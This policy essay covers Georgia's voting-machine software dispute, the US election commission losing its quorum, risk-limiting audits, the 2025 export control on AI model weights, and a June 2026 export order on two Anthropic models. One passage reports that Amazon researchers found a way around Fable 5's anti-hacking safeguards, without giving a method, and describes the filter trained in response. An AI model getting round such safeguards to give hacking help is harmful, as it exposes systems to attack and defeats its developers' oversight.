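In 2023 Georgia announced that it would not install the corrected software until after the November 2024 presidential election. State officials argued that an earlier date was unrealistic because staff would have had to update machines in 159 counties while preparing for a series of elections, according to WABE's *Critics blast Georgia's plan to delay software updates on its voting machines*. Gabriel Sterling, the chief operating officer of the secretary of state's office, called Halderman's claims "theoretical in many ways". The state planned instead to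 visit each county for a "health check", which would include comparing hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the software.

A technical report also supported Georgia's position. Dominion's lawyers had hired MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, to assess the proposed attacks. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) assumed that the attacks would work on a machine in a laboratory and examined whether anyone could carry them out in a real election. It judged all six scenarios "operationally infeasible". Five would affect too few votes because they worked on only one device at a time. The sixth could in principle spread further, but MITRE expected election officials to prevent the access to software and equipment that it would require.

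MITRE stated that its main assumption was "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. Critics attacked this assumption more than MITRE's reasoning. In January 2021, local officials in Coffee County, Georgia, had let outsiders into the election office, and the outsiders copied the state's voting software. The copies later reached an unknown number of people. More than 25 specialists in computer and election security signed a letter asking MITRE to withdraw its report. Halderman also objected that MITRE had never examined the equipment.

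Dominion paid for MITRE's review and the plaintiffs engaged Halderman, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. They disagreed mainly about whether locks, keys and county staff would protect the machines. The critics had the better evidence, because these safeguards had already failed in one county, and relying on them was a poor reason to wait another eighteen months. Georgia had a stronger practical argument, that a rushed update in 159 counties could itself have caused breakdowns on polling day. An official has to weigh that likely nuisance against an attack that might never happen.

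The health checks were a weak substitute. A matching hash would confirm only that a machine was running the certified version, which contained the flaws. According to Halderman, Georgia's procedure also relied on the machine's own software to report its hash, so malicious software could report the expected one. Hardware attestation is meant to remove this same weakness from AI systems. A county can avoid it by examining the stored files with separate, trusted equipment, although this takes more time and skill than reading a number from a screen.

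The update was still in dispute almost two years after the 2024 election. WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that a divided State Election Board had voted to require the secretary of state to install it. The vote came more than three years after the commission certified the first corrected version and about a month before the midterm elections. The board also wanted copies of the machines' hard drives sent to the US Department of Justice, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, and it authorised its director to seek federal help if the secretary of state did not comply.

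Halderman has proposed that the commission decertify a vulnerable version once a corrected one is available, which would push states to update. This would work in the states that require a federal certificate. But a certifier with that power could also put a state's machines out of use shortly before an election, and the events of 2025 and 2026 have made it more important to ask who would control the certifier.

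### The commission loses its commissioners

By law, the commission has four members, and most official actions need three votes. No more than two members are meant to come from the same party. One of the Republicans, Donald Palmer, resigned on 30 April 2026. On 9 July the White House dismissed the two Democrats, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, by email and let the remaining Republican, Christy McCormick, resign. The White House said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections. It cited *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission.

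To prepare for a gap, all four members of the commission voted on 29 April, the day before Palmer left, to give the executive director and general counsel new four-year terms and to update the succession plan. Hicks (2026) certified the vote in *Reappointment of Executive Director and General Counsel*. The reappointments were useful because only the commissioners can fill those two posts.

Certification continued after the dismissals. The staff approved a change order for several Hart systems on 15 July, six days later, and another on 8 October. In mid-September, after a process of almost two years, they certified a system from VotingWorks, the first open-source voting machine to receive federal approval. Anyone can read its source code, but the certificate still covers a particular build. Federal certification is voluntary, but a manufacturer without it has a small market. In *Despite Trump’s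 efforts to kneecap it* (Stella, 2026), VotingWorks' director, Ben Adida, said the company could now offer its machine in almost every state, compared with very few before.

The commission now has no commissioners, so its staff cannot change the guidelines or adopt new policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) reports that the commission has lacked a quorum twice before, from December 2010 to January 2015 and from March 2018 to February 2019, and that both gaps noticeably delayed updates to the guidelines and the accreditation of laboratories. Delays in accreditation could be serious because so few laboratories do this work. Two of them, SLI Compliance and Pro V&V, handled the recent change orders for Hart, Clear Ballot, Liberty Vote and MicroVote.

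A whitelist can therefore keep working for a while without its leaders if the staff have written procedures and the authority to follow them. It works less well when a new kind of flaw, like that in Georgia's machines, calls for a new requirement.

### Can a president decertify a machine?

In March 2025, before the dismissals, President Trump issued an executive order giving the commission 180 days to amend the guidelines, recertify machines under the new version where appropriate, and rescind all certificates based on earlier standards. State election officials and attorneys general replied, in comments published by States United (2025), that there was no lawful way to decertify machines as the order required. Nineteen states had sued, and litigation over the order was still pending in September 2026.

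The commission did not carry out a mass decertification. It did adopt the policy for end-of-life machines, and McCormick said the work had begun "in accordance with the president's order", according to the Democracy Docket opinion article *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump’s Bidding on Voting Machines?* The final policy covers only machines that nobody uses in federal elections, so it cannot remove any machines from polling places.

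Defenders of presidential control can argue that the commission is part of the executive branch, and that after *Slaughter* a president may dismiss commissioners who refuse to follow his policy. Opponents can point out that Congress gave the commission four seats and a three-vote rule, so neither party can act alone. *Trump’s Elections Power Play and the Voting Machines*, an essay about the 2025 order, argues that a president who directed the commission would destroy the partisan balance at the centre of its design.

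Even if a president may dismiss the commissioners, that does not necessarily entitle him to do their job. The dismissals made the order harder to carry out because they removed the only people who could adopt the new standards it required, and replacements need the Senate's approval. Before the dismissals, the White House had apparently explored another route, declaring a national emergency over alleged flaws in voting machines, according to Sobhan (2026), in *Trump looked to bypass federal election agency, report says*.

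The staff can still decertify a machine, but a memo they published in August limits them to existing standards and a detailed, multi-step procedure. Democracy Docket's *Federal voting commission says it can’t change rules after Trump sacked leadership* explains that departing from the procedure would probably bring lawsuits from states and manufacturers. The Center for American Progress' *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* (2026) stresses that decertification follows an established process based on facts. Hovland, who co-wrote that analysis for the think tank, is one of the dismissed commissioners, so he knows the procedure well but is not a neutral source.

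This protection has one gap. Just Security's *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* notes that the agency cannot process formal appeals against decertification while its commissioners' seats are empty. If the staff decertified a machine, rightly or wrongly, the manufacturer would probably have to go to court, perhaps with an election weeks away.

The effect of a federal decertification would also differ from state to state. Ohio law requires newer machines to have a federal certification number, so losing certification could put a county's equipment in legal doubt. In Florida it might change nothing. In a 2008 survey by GAO, the congressional watchdog, 26 of 32 respondents said that their state could revoke its own approval after a federal decertification. The answers are old, but they suggest how a voluntary federal list can become binding through state law.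 States that write their own standards are less exposed to a bad decision by the federal certifier, but they have to run their own testing programmes.

### Checking the result on paper

Election officials can also protect a result without knowing what software the machines ran. Federal law requires voting systems to produce a permanent paper record that people can recount by hand. If voters have marked or checked the paper, auditors can compare a sample of it with the machines' result.

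In a risk-limiting audit, auditors keep sampling ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they cannot get it, they count all the ballots by hand. The "risk limit" is the highest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong winner, for example 5%.

Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45%. One common method starts with a score of 1. The auditors draw paper ballots at random, and for each one they multiply the score by the reported share of that candidate divided by 50%, the share in a tie:

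*ballot for Alice: score × 0.55 / 0.50 = score × 1.1*

*ballot for Bob: score × 0.45 / 0.50 = score × 0.9*

The auditors stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit. If Alice had really tied or lost, the score would tend to stay level or fall, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20. If the reported shares are correct, the auditors need about 600 ballots on average, and this number barely depends on whether 100,000 or five million people voted. In a close race of 50.5% to 49.5%, the average rises to about 60,000 ballots, so a small county may as well count every ballot.

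The calculation in a risk-limiting audit uses no hash, certificate or version number. The audit would catch a wrong winner whether the cause was an attack, an honest programming mistake or a machine that no laboratory had tested. In this respect it resembles a use rule, because officials must show that the result is right, whatever tool produced it. A pharmacist who works out a dose separately from the dosing assistant makes a similar check. But a risk-limiting audit protects the outcome of a contest as a whole, so it suits elections better than medicine, where one wrong dose can kill a patient even if the other 9,999 were correct. Audits also don't address machines that break down or reveal how somebody voted, so testing before the election is still useful for those problems.

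The method also depends on having an accurate paper record. Halderman reported in 2023 that Louisiana used the ImageCast X for early voting without any paper ballot, which would leave auditors nothing to sample. Georgia's machines print the voter's choices on a ballot as both text and a QR code, and the scanners count the QR code. An audit of the text would reveal a mismatch, and MITRE relied partly on this when it judged the attacks infeasible. But according to Halderman's report, Georgia required a risk-limiting audit of only one contest every two years, so most contests had no such protection.

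If faulty or malicious software changed the text as well, every record would agree, so the audit would confirm the wrong result and only the voter could notice the error. In a mock election, Halderman and his students altered one vote on each printout, and only about 6% of participants reported it. University of Georgia researchers who watched real voters in November 2020 found that 51% barely glanced at their printed ballots, even after poll workers had prompted them to look. Halderman therefore prefers ballots that voters mark by hand, with machines like the ImageCast X for those who need them. Hand-marked ballots let the audit start from a record made without software.

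## The 2025 US export control on model weights and its exemption for open models

US export controls mostly cover products by description, whereas a federal certificate for a voting machine covers one named build. Officials list technical traits, and any product with those traits may need a licence to leave the country. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration applied this method to AI models. It controlled the export of weights of very large closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and exempted open-weight models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the control, and it formally repealed the control in November 2026.

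### Listed items and forbidden uses

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department may require licences for items on its Commerce Control List, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains. One entry covers chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, a figure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The entry names no manufacturer. Companies check each new chip against the description, and if it qualifies, the control applies from the first sale.

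This half of the system lists the items that need permission to be exported, which makes it the reverse of a whitelist. Anything that nobody has thought to describe can usually be exported freely.

The other half consists of rules about end uses and end users, which can apply to goods that are not on the list. An exporter can ship an ordinary office laptop to most destinations without a licence, but she needs one if she knows that a foreign missile programme will use it. The government also names particular companies and people who may not receive certain goods without a licence. These use rules depend on what the exporter knows about her customer, and a customer's plans are much easier to hide than the chip performance listed on a data sheet.

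### What entry 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. It defined parameters as every value that a model learns in training, so the entry covered the weights but not the chat window, prompt or filters around them.

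The bureau considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, but accepted that better measures might emerge. It saw no point in a lower threshold, because smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered their own. But it expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities, such as developing biological weapons, significantly easier.

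The rule showed how to count operations for a simple network. Each weight needs about two operations when the network processes a piece of data and another four when training adjusts the weight, which gives:

*training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data*

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion word fragments. The training takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 40 trillion fragments takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the entry applies.

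The bureau largely closed a loophole that this way of counting could have left for small models distilled from large ones. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were private, the developer had to add the operations that trained it as well, so a small model's total could include that of a controlled model.

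### Who could receive the weights

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, but the bureau created an exception for organisations headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners.

| Recipient's headquarters | Treatment of controlled weights |
|---|---|
| The United States or a listed partner, such as Japan, Germany or Taiwan | No licence needed if the recipient met the exception's conditions, even for storage in most other countries |
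| Most other countries, such as India, Brazil or Poland | Licence needed, with a presumption that the bureau would refuse it |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licence needed, with the same presumption; the exception did not allow storage there by anyone |

The main condition was security. The recipient had to keep the weights in a facility that would meet specified parts of the bureau's new data centre guidelines by January 2026. The bureau reasoned that a single theft could be irreversible, because thieves can copy weights to any number of computers.

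The rule placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet. A hospital in Warsaw could not easily have obtained a controlled model's weights, but it could still have sent the model questions online. In this respect the control on weights was narrower than a medical whitelist, because it restricted where the weights could go without limiting what people asked the model to do.

### Two exclusions and a moving line

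The first exclusion from Entry 4E091 was for any model with published weights. The second was for closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on a set of widely used benchmarks.

The second exclusion could remove models from control without any decision by the government. For example, an American company might have three closed models, Alder, Birch and Cedar. At first, matching the best open model would take 0.8 × 10^26 operations, so the basic threshold of 10^26 determines which models need a licence. A foreign laboratory then publishes Willow, a much stronger open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match.

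| Closed model | Training operations | Before Willow | After Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1.2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Cedar | 5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

Nobody at the Commerce Department had to approve the change. The company could classify its own models, relying on published guidance or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau to classify them. Officials might therefore help measure the threshold, but they did not set it. The threshold could also only rise, because nobody could withdraw Willow once it had been published.

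The bureau reasoned that a spy has no incentive to steal Birch when Willow is better and free. This is persuasive, but the test compared how much computation was used to train the models, not how well they performed. Suppose Birch's developers had used such efficient methods that Birch still beat Willow. The controls would still have stopped applying to Birch, because its training took fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations. The number of operations needed to match Willow was also uncertain, since it depends on how efficient the developer is.

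The line between controlled and exempt models would probably have moved often. If the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates, most closed models would have stayed controlled for less than a year. A delay of that length fits the bureau's aim of having powerful models spread in stages, so that people could study the risks of each generation first.

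### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

The operation count included all later training, so fine-tuning could only increase a closed model's total. If a Japanese hospital group received a controlled model and fine-tuned it on patient records, the new weights would be controlled too. For models produced abroad, a note in the rule explicitly included fine-tuned or quantised versions. These were controlled even if the extra training was done on ordinary chips.

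Unlike a hash, this definition would still have covered a 4-bit copy of a model under entry 4E091, because the copy has the same training history as the original. However, an inspector who finds unlabelled weights on a server cannot tell from the file how many operations produced them, and would need the developer's records or a fingerprint check that links the copy to a known model.

A separate allowance let developers train a published model further and keep the result private without losing the exemption, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. After Willow's release, the allowance would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Typical fine-tuning uses a small fraction of that, so almost every fine-tuned open model would have been within the allowance. A developer who exceeded it could still have avoided the control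 by publishing the new weights.

### Why the bureau exempted open weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open models mainly because it knew of none that had reached 10^26 operations and judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build specialised products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models for themselves.

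An advocate of stricter controls could reply that publishing weights is the most complete form of export. A developer applying to send one copy of a controlled model to a hospital in Poland would probably have been refused a licence, but could have posted the same file online without one, making it available to everyone, including the Chinese military. The exemption also had no upper limit. The bureau promised to monitor open models and reconsider the exemption if the risks grew, but any change would come too late for weights already public.

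Supporters of open models also had reason to worry, because the exemption applied only "for now" and a start-up planning to build on open weights for five years could not be sure it would last. Developers of closed models could complain that the burden fell on the companies that guarded their weights most carefully. In practice, much of the opposition was to the rule as a whole. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that companies such as Nvidia, whose chips were the rule's other main target, opposed it as soon as the government announced it.

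The exclusion for weaker closed models is easier to defend on security grounds than the exemption for publication, because requiring a licence for a closed model protects very little when anyone can download a better one for free. But requiring a licence to publish model weights would have raised a constitutional question that the government had already struggled with in the 1990s.

### The encryption precedent

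Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Until 1996 the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed source code, but that a floppy disk containing the same code needed a licence. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, later took advantage of this distinction by publishing its source code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

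President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996, but publishing the code online still required a licence. The government said it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveyed. The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted this explanation in the encryption software entry of its 2025 rule.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the controls in court. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour, holding that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas and that requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online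 without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Later amendments removed most published encryption code from the regulations.

The lawsuits were only part of the reason. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption too, so American companies were losing sales for little gain in security. Online shopping also needed encryption that worked across borders.

The precedent helps explain why the 2025 rule left published weights alone, but it does not settle whether the government could control them. The "functional capacity" argument seems stronger for weights than it was for encryption, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can read 70 billion numbers that way. Researchers do, however, study weights to learn how models work. The practical case for control is also somewhat stronger, because a competent mathematician could write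 an encryption program on a home computer, but training a model with 10^26 operations takes thousands of advanced chips, many of which the United States can control. Once someone publishes the weights, though, they spread as easily as PGP did.

### Non-enforcement, then repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Some headlines described this as a repeal, including Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But in one version of its press release, the department said only that it had "initiated" a rescission, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

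The bureau's first attempt at a formal replacement was a final rule that it sent to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The control on sending large closed weights abroad therefore remained in effect that summer, although officials had said they would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the old rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

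The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It removed entry 4E091 and most of the rest of the 2025 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau added an end-use control on chips rather than a new entry for model weights, so the government has moved from describing dangerous models to restricting who may use the hardware that trains and runs them.

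Under the new control, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster note that linked data centres count together towards the threshold, and that a centre that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those suggesting products in online shops.

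Compliance now depends on knowing who the customers are and who owns them. The threshold also restricts training far more than fine-tuning. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about four days to fine-tune an open model with a thousandth as much computation. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to alter a leading open-weight model without reaching the threshold, and it would need no licence to download the weights.

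Export law can still cover closed models after the repeal. The older end-use and end-user rules remain, and in June 2026, while entry 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced, the government issued a separate export order covering two Anthropic models.

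## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government issued an export order to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models, and withdrew it 18 days later. The order named the models and also restricted their use online, whereas the 2025 control on weights had covered any model that fitted a technical description and left people abroad free to use such a model over the internet.

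### 2 June: a voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Participating developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

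The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government and the developer would then choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model, but the clause did not affect the government's existing powers under export law.

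### 12 June: the order

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Anthropic offered it to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Accounts of what happened next differ. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull the model back and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered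 export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could do the same things without any bypass.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Violations could bring criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

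### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

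Mayer Brown's lawyers think this may be the first time the department has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The 2025 rule covered model weights, which are files that someone could send abroad. Export law defines technology roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that the government was trying to control the model's answers, because information that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count as technology. If so, a ban on all foreign access is hard to justify if Anthropic's filters can separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

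The order also treated remote access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that letting people use software on someone else's server is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not a copy of the model. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today.

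The order was also much broader than the stated threat. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it odd that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict people from every country. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for widely distributed software. That argument would be stronger for a model with open weights, since the public could use Fable 5 but not download it.

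The government had some grounds for the order. US law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis. The weakest step in the government's argument is probably the claim that using a model remotely amounts to receiving it.

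### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in a federal court in Washington. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

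Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the suit settled nothing about remote access, and the department can still make the same claim about another model.

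### 26 and 30 June: the exemption and the reversal

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first (Mayer Brown's note says one week). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that adequate safeguards existed for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

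On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that this filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for the government's own tests.

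| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Vetted Glasswing partners | The general public |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | About 100 approved organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding other Glasswing partners | The general public, including users abroad |

### From two named models to a list of users

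The first letter restricted two models and left all others alone, which is close to the opposite of a whitelist. The second created a whitelist of users. For four days, approved companies could use Mythos 5, while nobody could use Fable 5, the better-protected version of the same model. This makes more sense if the danger depends on who uses the model rather than on the model itself, because officials can vet 100 organisations but could not vet the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable 5.

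Anthropic already had its own list of trusted users. On 2 June, the day of the executive order, it had announced that 150 more organisations in 15 countries would get access. The organisations approved on 26 June were American, so foreign partners had to wait. The government kept a say in who could use Mythos 5 even after the licence requirement ended, because Anthropic continued to work with it on giving the model to more partners at home and abroad.

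Naming a model is a poor way to deal with changes to it. The main technical change between the first letter and the last was a new filter around Fable 5. But the sentence of the third letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) lifts the requirement from "the Mythos or Fable models" without mentioning the filter. If Anthropic later loosened the filter because programmers complained, that wording would not bring the requirement back. Officials would have to learn of the change, largely from Anthropic, and write another letter.

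A list of approved users works better in one respect when a model is updated, because an approved electricity company is still the same company after Anthropic retrains its model. But officials approved the company to use a model with particular abilities. If the next version is far better at breaking into computers, the company's security may no longer be good enough to prevent its theft.

### A fast order with a high cost

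The order took effect within hours because one company, Anthropic, controlled access to every copy of both models. By comparison, federal testing and certification of corrected software for the ImageCast X voting machine took about five months. R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Anthropic served as the chokepoint here, but the objection is sound for open weights. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have stopped the company's own service but left every downloaded copy running.

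Control through one company was also very imprecise. The order was meant to keep the models from foreign spies, but American customers lost access too, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users at short notice. The NSA, which was using Mythos 5, was among those affected.

Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had almost no notice. Suppose a clinic in Ohio had used a dosing assistant built on Fable 5. The assistant would have failed on a Friday evening, and the supplier's quickest fix would have been to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that the order did not cover. The clinic would then have been getting dosing advice from a model it had never tested for that purpose. Anyone who relies on a single company's model runs this risk, whether the government or the company cuts off access.

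The order may also have encouraged other countries to depend less on American AI. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, reports renewed interest in AI that countries control themselves. Open-weight models are an obvious choice because a US order cannot switch off a model stored on a hospital's own computers. If many governments respond this way, the next such order will have less effect.

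### Were similar abilities already available?

The security case for the order is fairly strong from Lutnick's position on 12 June. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. Three days after its release, officials had evidence that somebody had got past those safeguards, and they could not immediately know how much of Mythos 5's ability was exposed. A successful attack on a bank or a power grid could not be undone, unlike a few days' suspension of the service.

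Critics answered that similar abilities were already spreading, and Nextgov reported that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of leading American ones. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code".

Anthropic's tests support part of this objection. The company found that several less capable models could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for other researchers to check. If the claim is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

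However, the tests do not show that an open model could match Mythos 5 at its best, and Anthropic says that none could. So the critics were probably right about the evidence that prompted the order, but they had not shown that the wider fear was baseless. The 2025 rule would have required some such comparison, because it released closed models from control once a published model had overtaken them, whereas the June order named two models without any such test.

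Even a lead of several months over open models is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. So the blanket order was hardest to defend in its effect on Mythos 5, because it took the model away from defenders for two weeks. The government corrected this on 26 June with an exemption that it could have issued with the original order.

### OpenAI's list and the unpublished framework

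On 26 June, the day of the exemption, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models and, at the government's request, limited them to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step and said it did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term default. Because the government made a request rather than issuing an order, excluded customers had no order to challenge in court.

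The government finished its voluntary framework by 3 August, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The largest companies agreed to it at a White House meeting the next day, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials now have a procedure they can repeat, but its text is secret. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House presented it to companies without letting them scan or photograph it. The Next Web adds that the threshold for covered models is classified, though the framework itself is not.

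Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several parts of the government take part in the 30-day review, during which the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Axios could not establish who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could.

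The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This protects small developers and researchers from a review they may be unable to afford. But it also means the government may examine a closed model for a month while an equally capable open model goes straight to the public. Open-model developers also had little say in the rules, since they were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

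In late September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. In mid-October, when the framework was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argued that the framework amounted to licensing in practice.

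Michael's remarks that month partly support Conner's view. Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, and handles the government's relations with AI companies. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line, he said they were, and he cited the June order as proof that the government would act. The review is still voluntary, but companies now know that officials issued the order on Anthropic's models after a disagreement.

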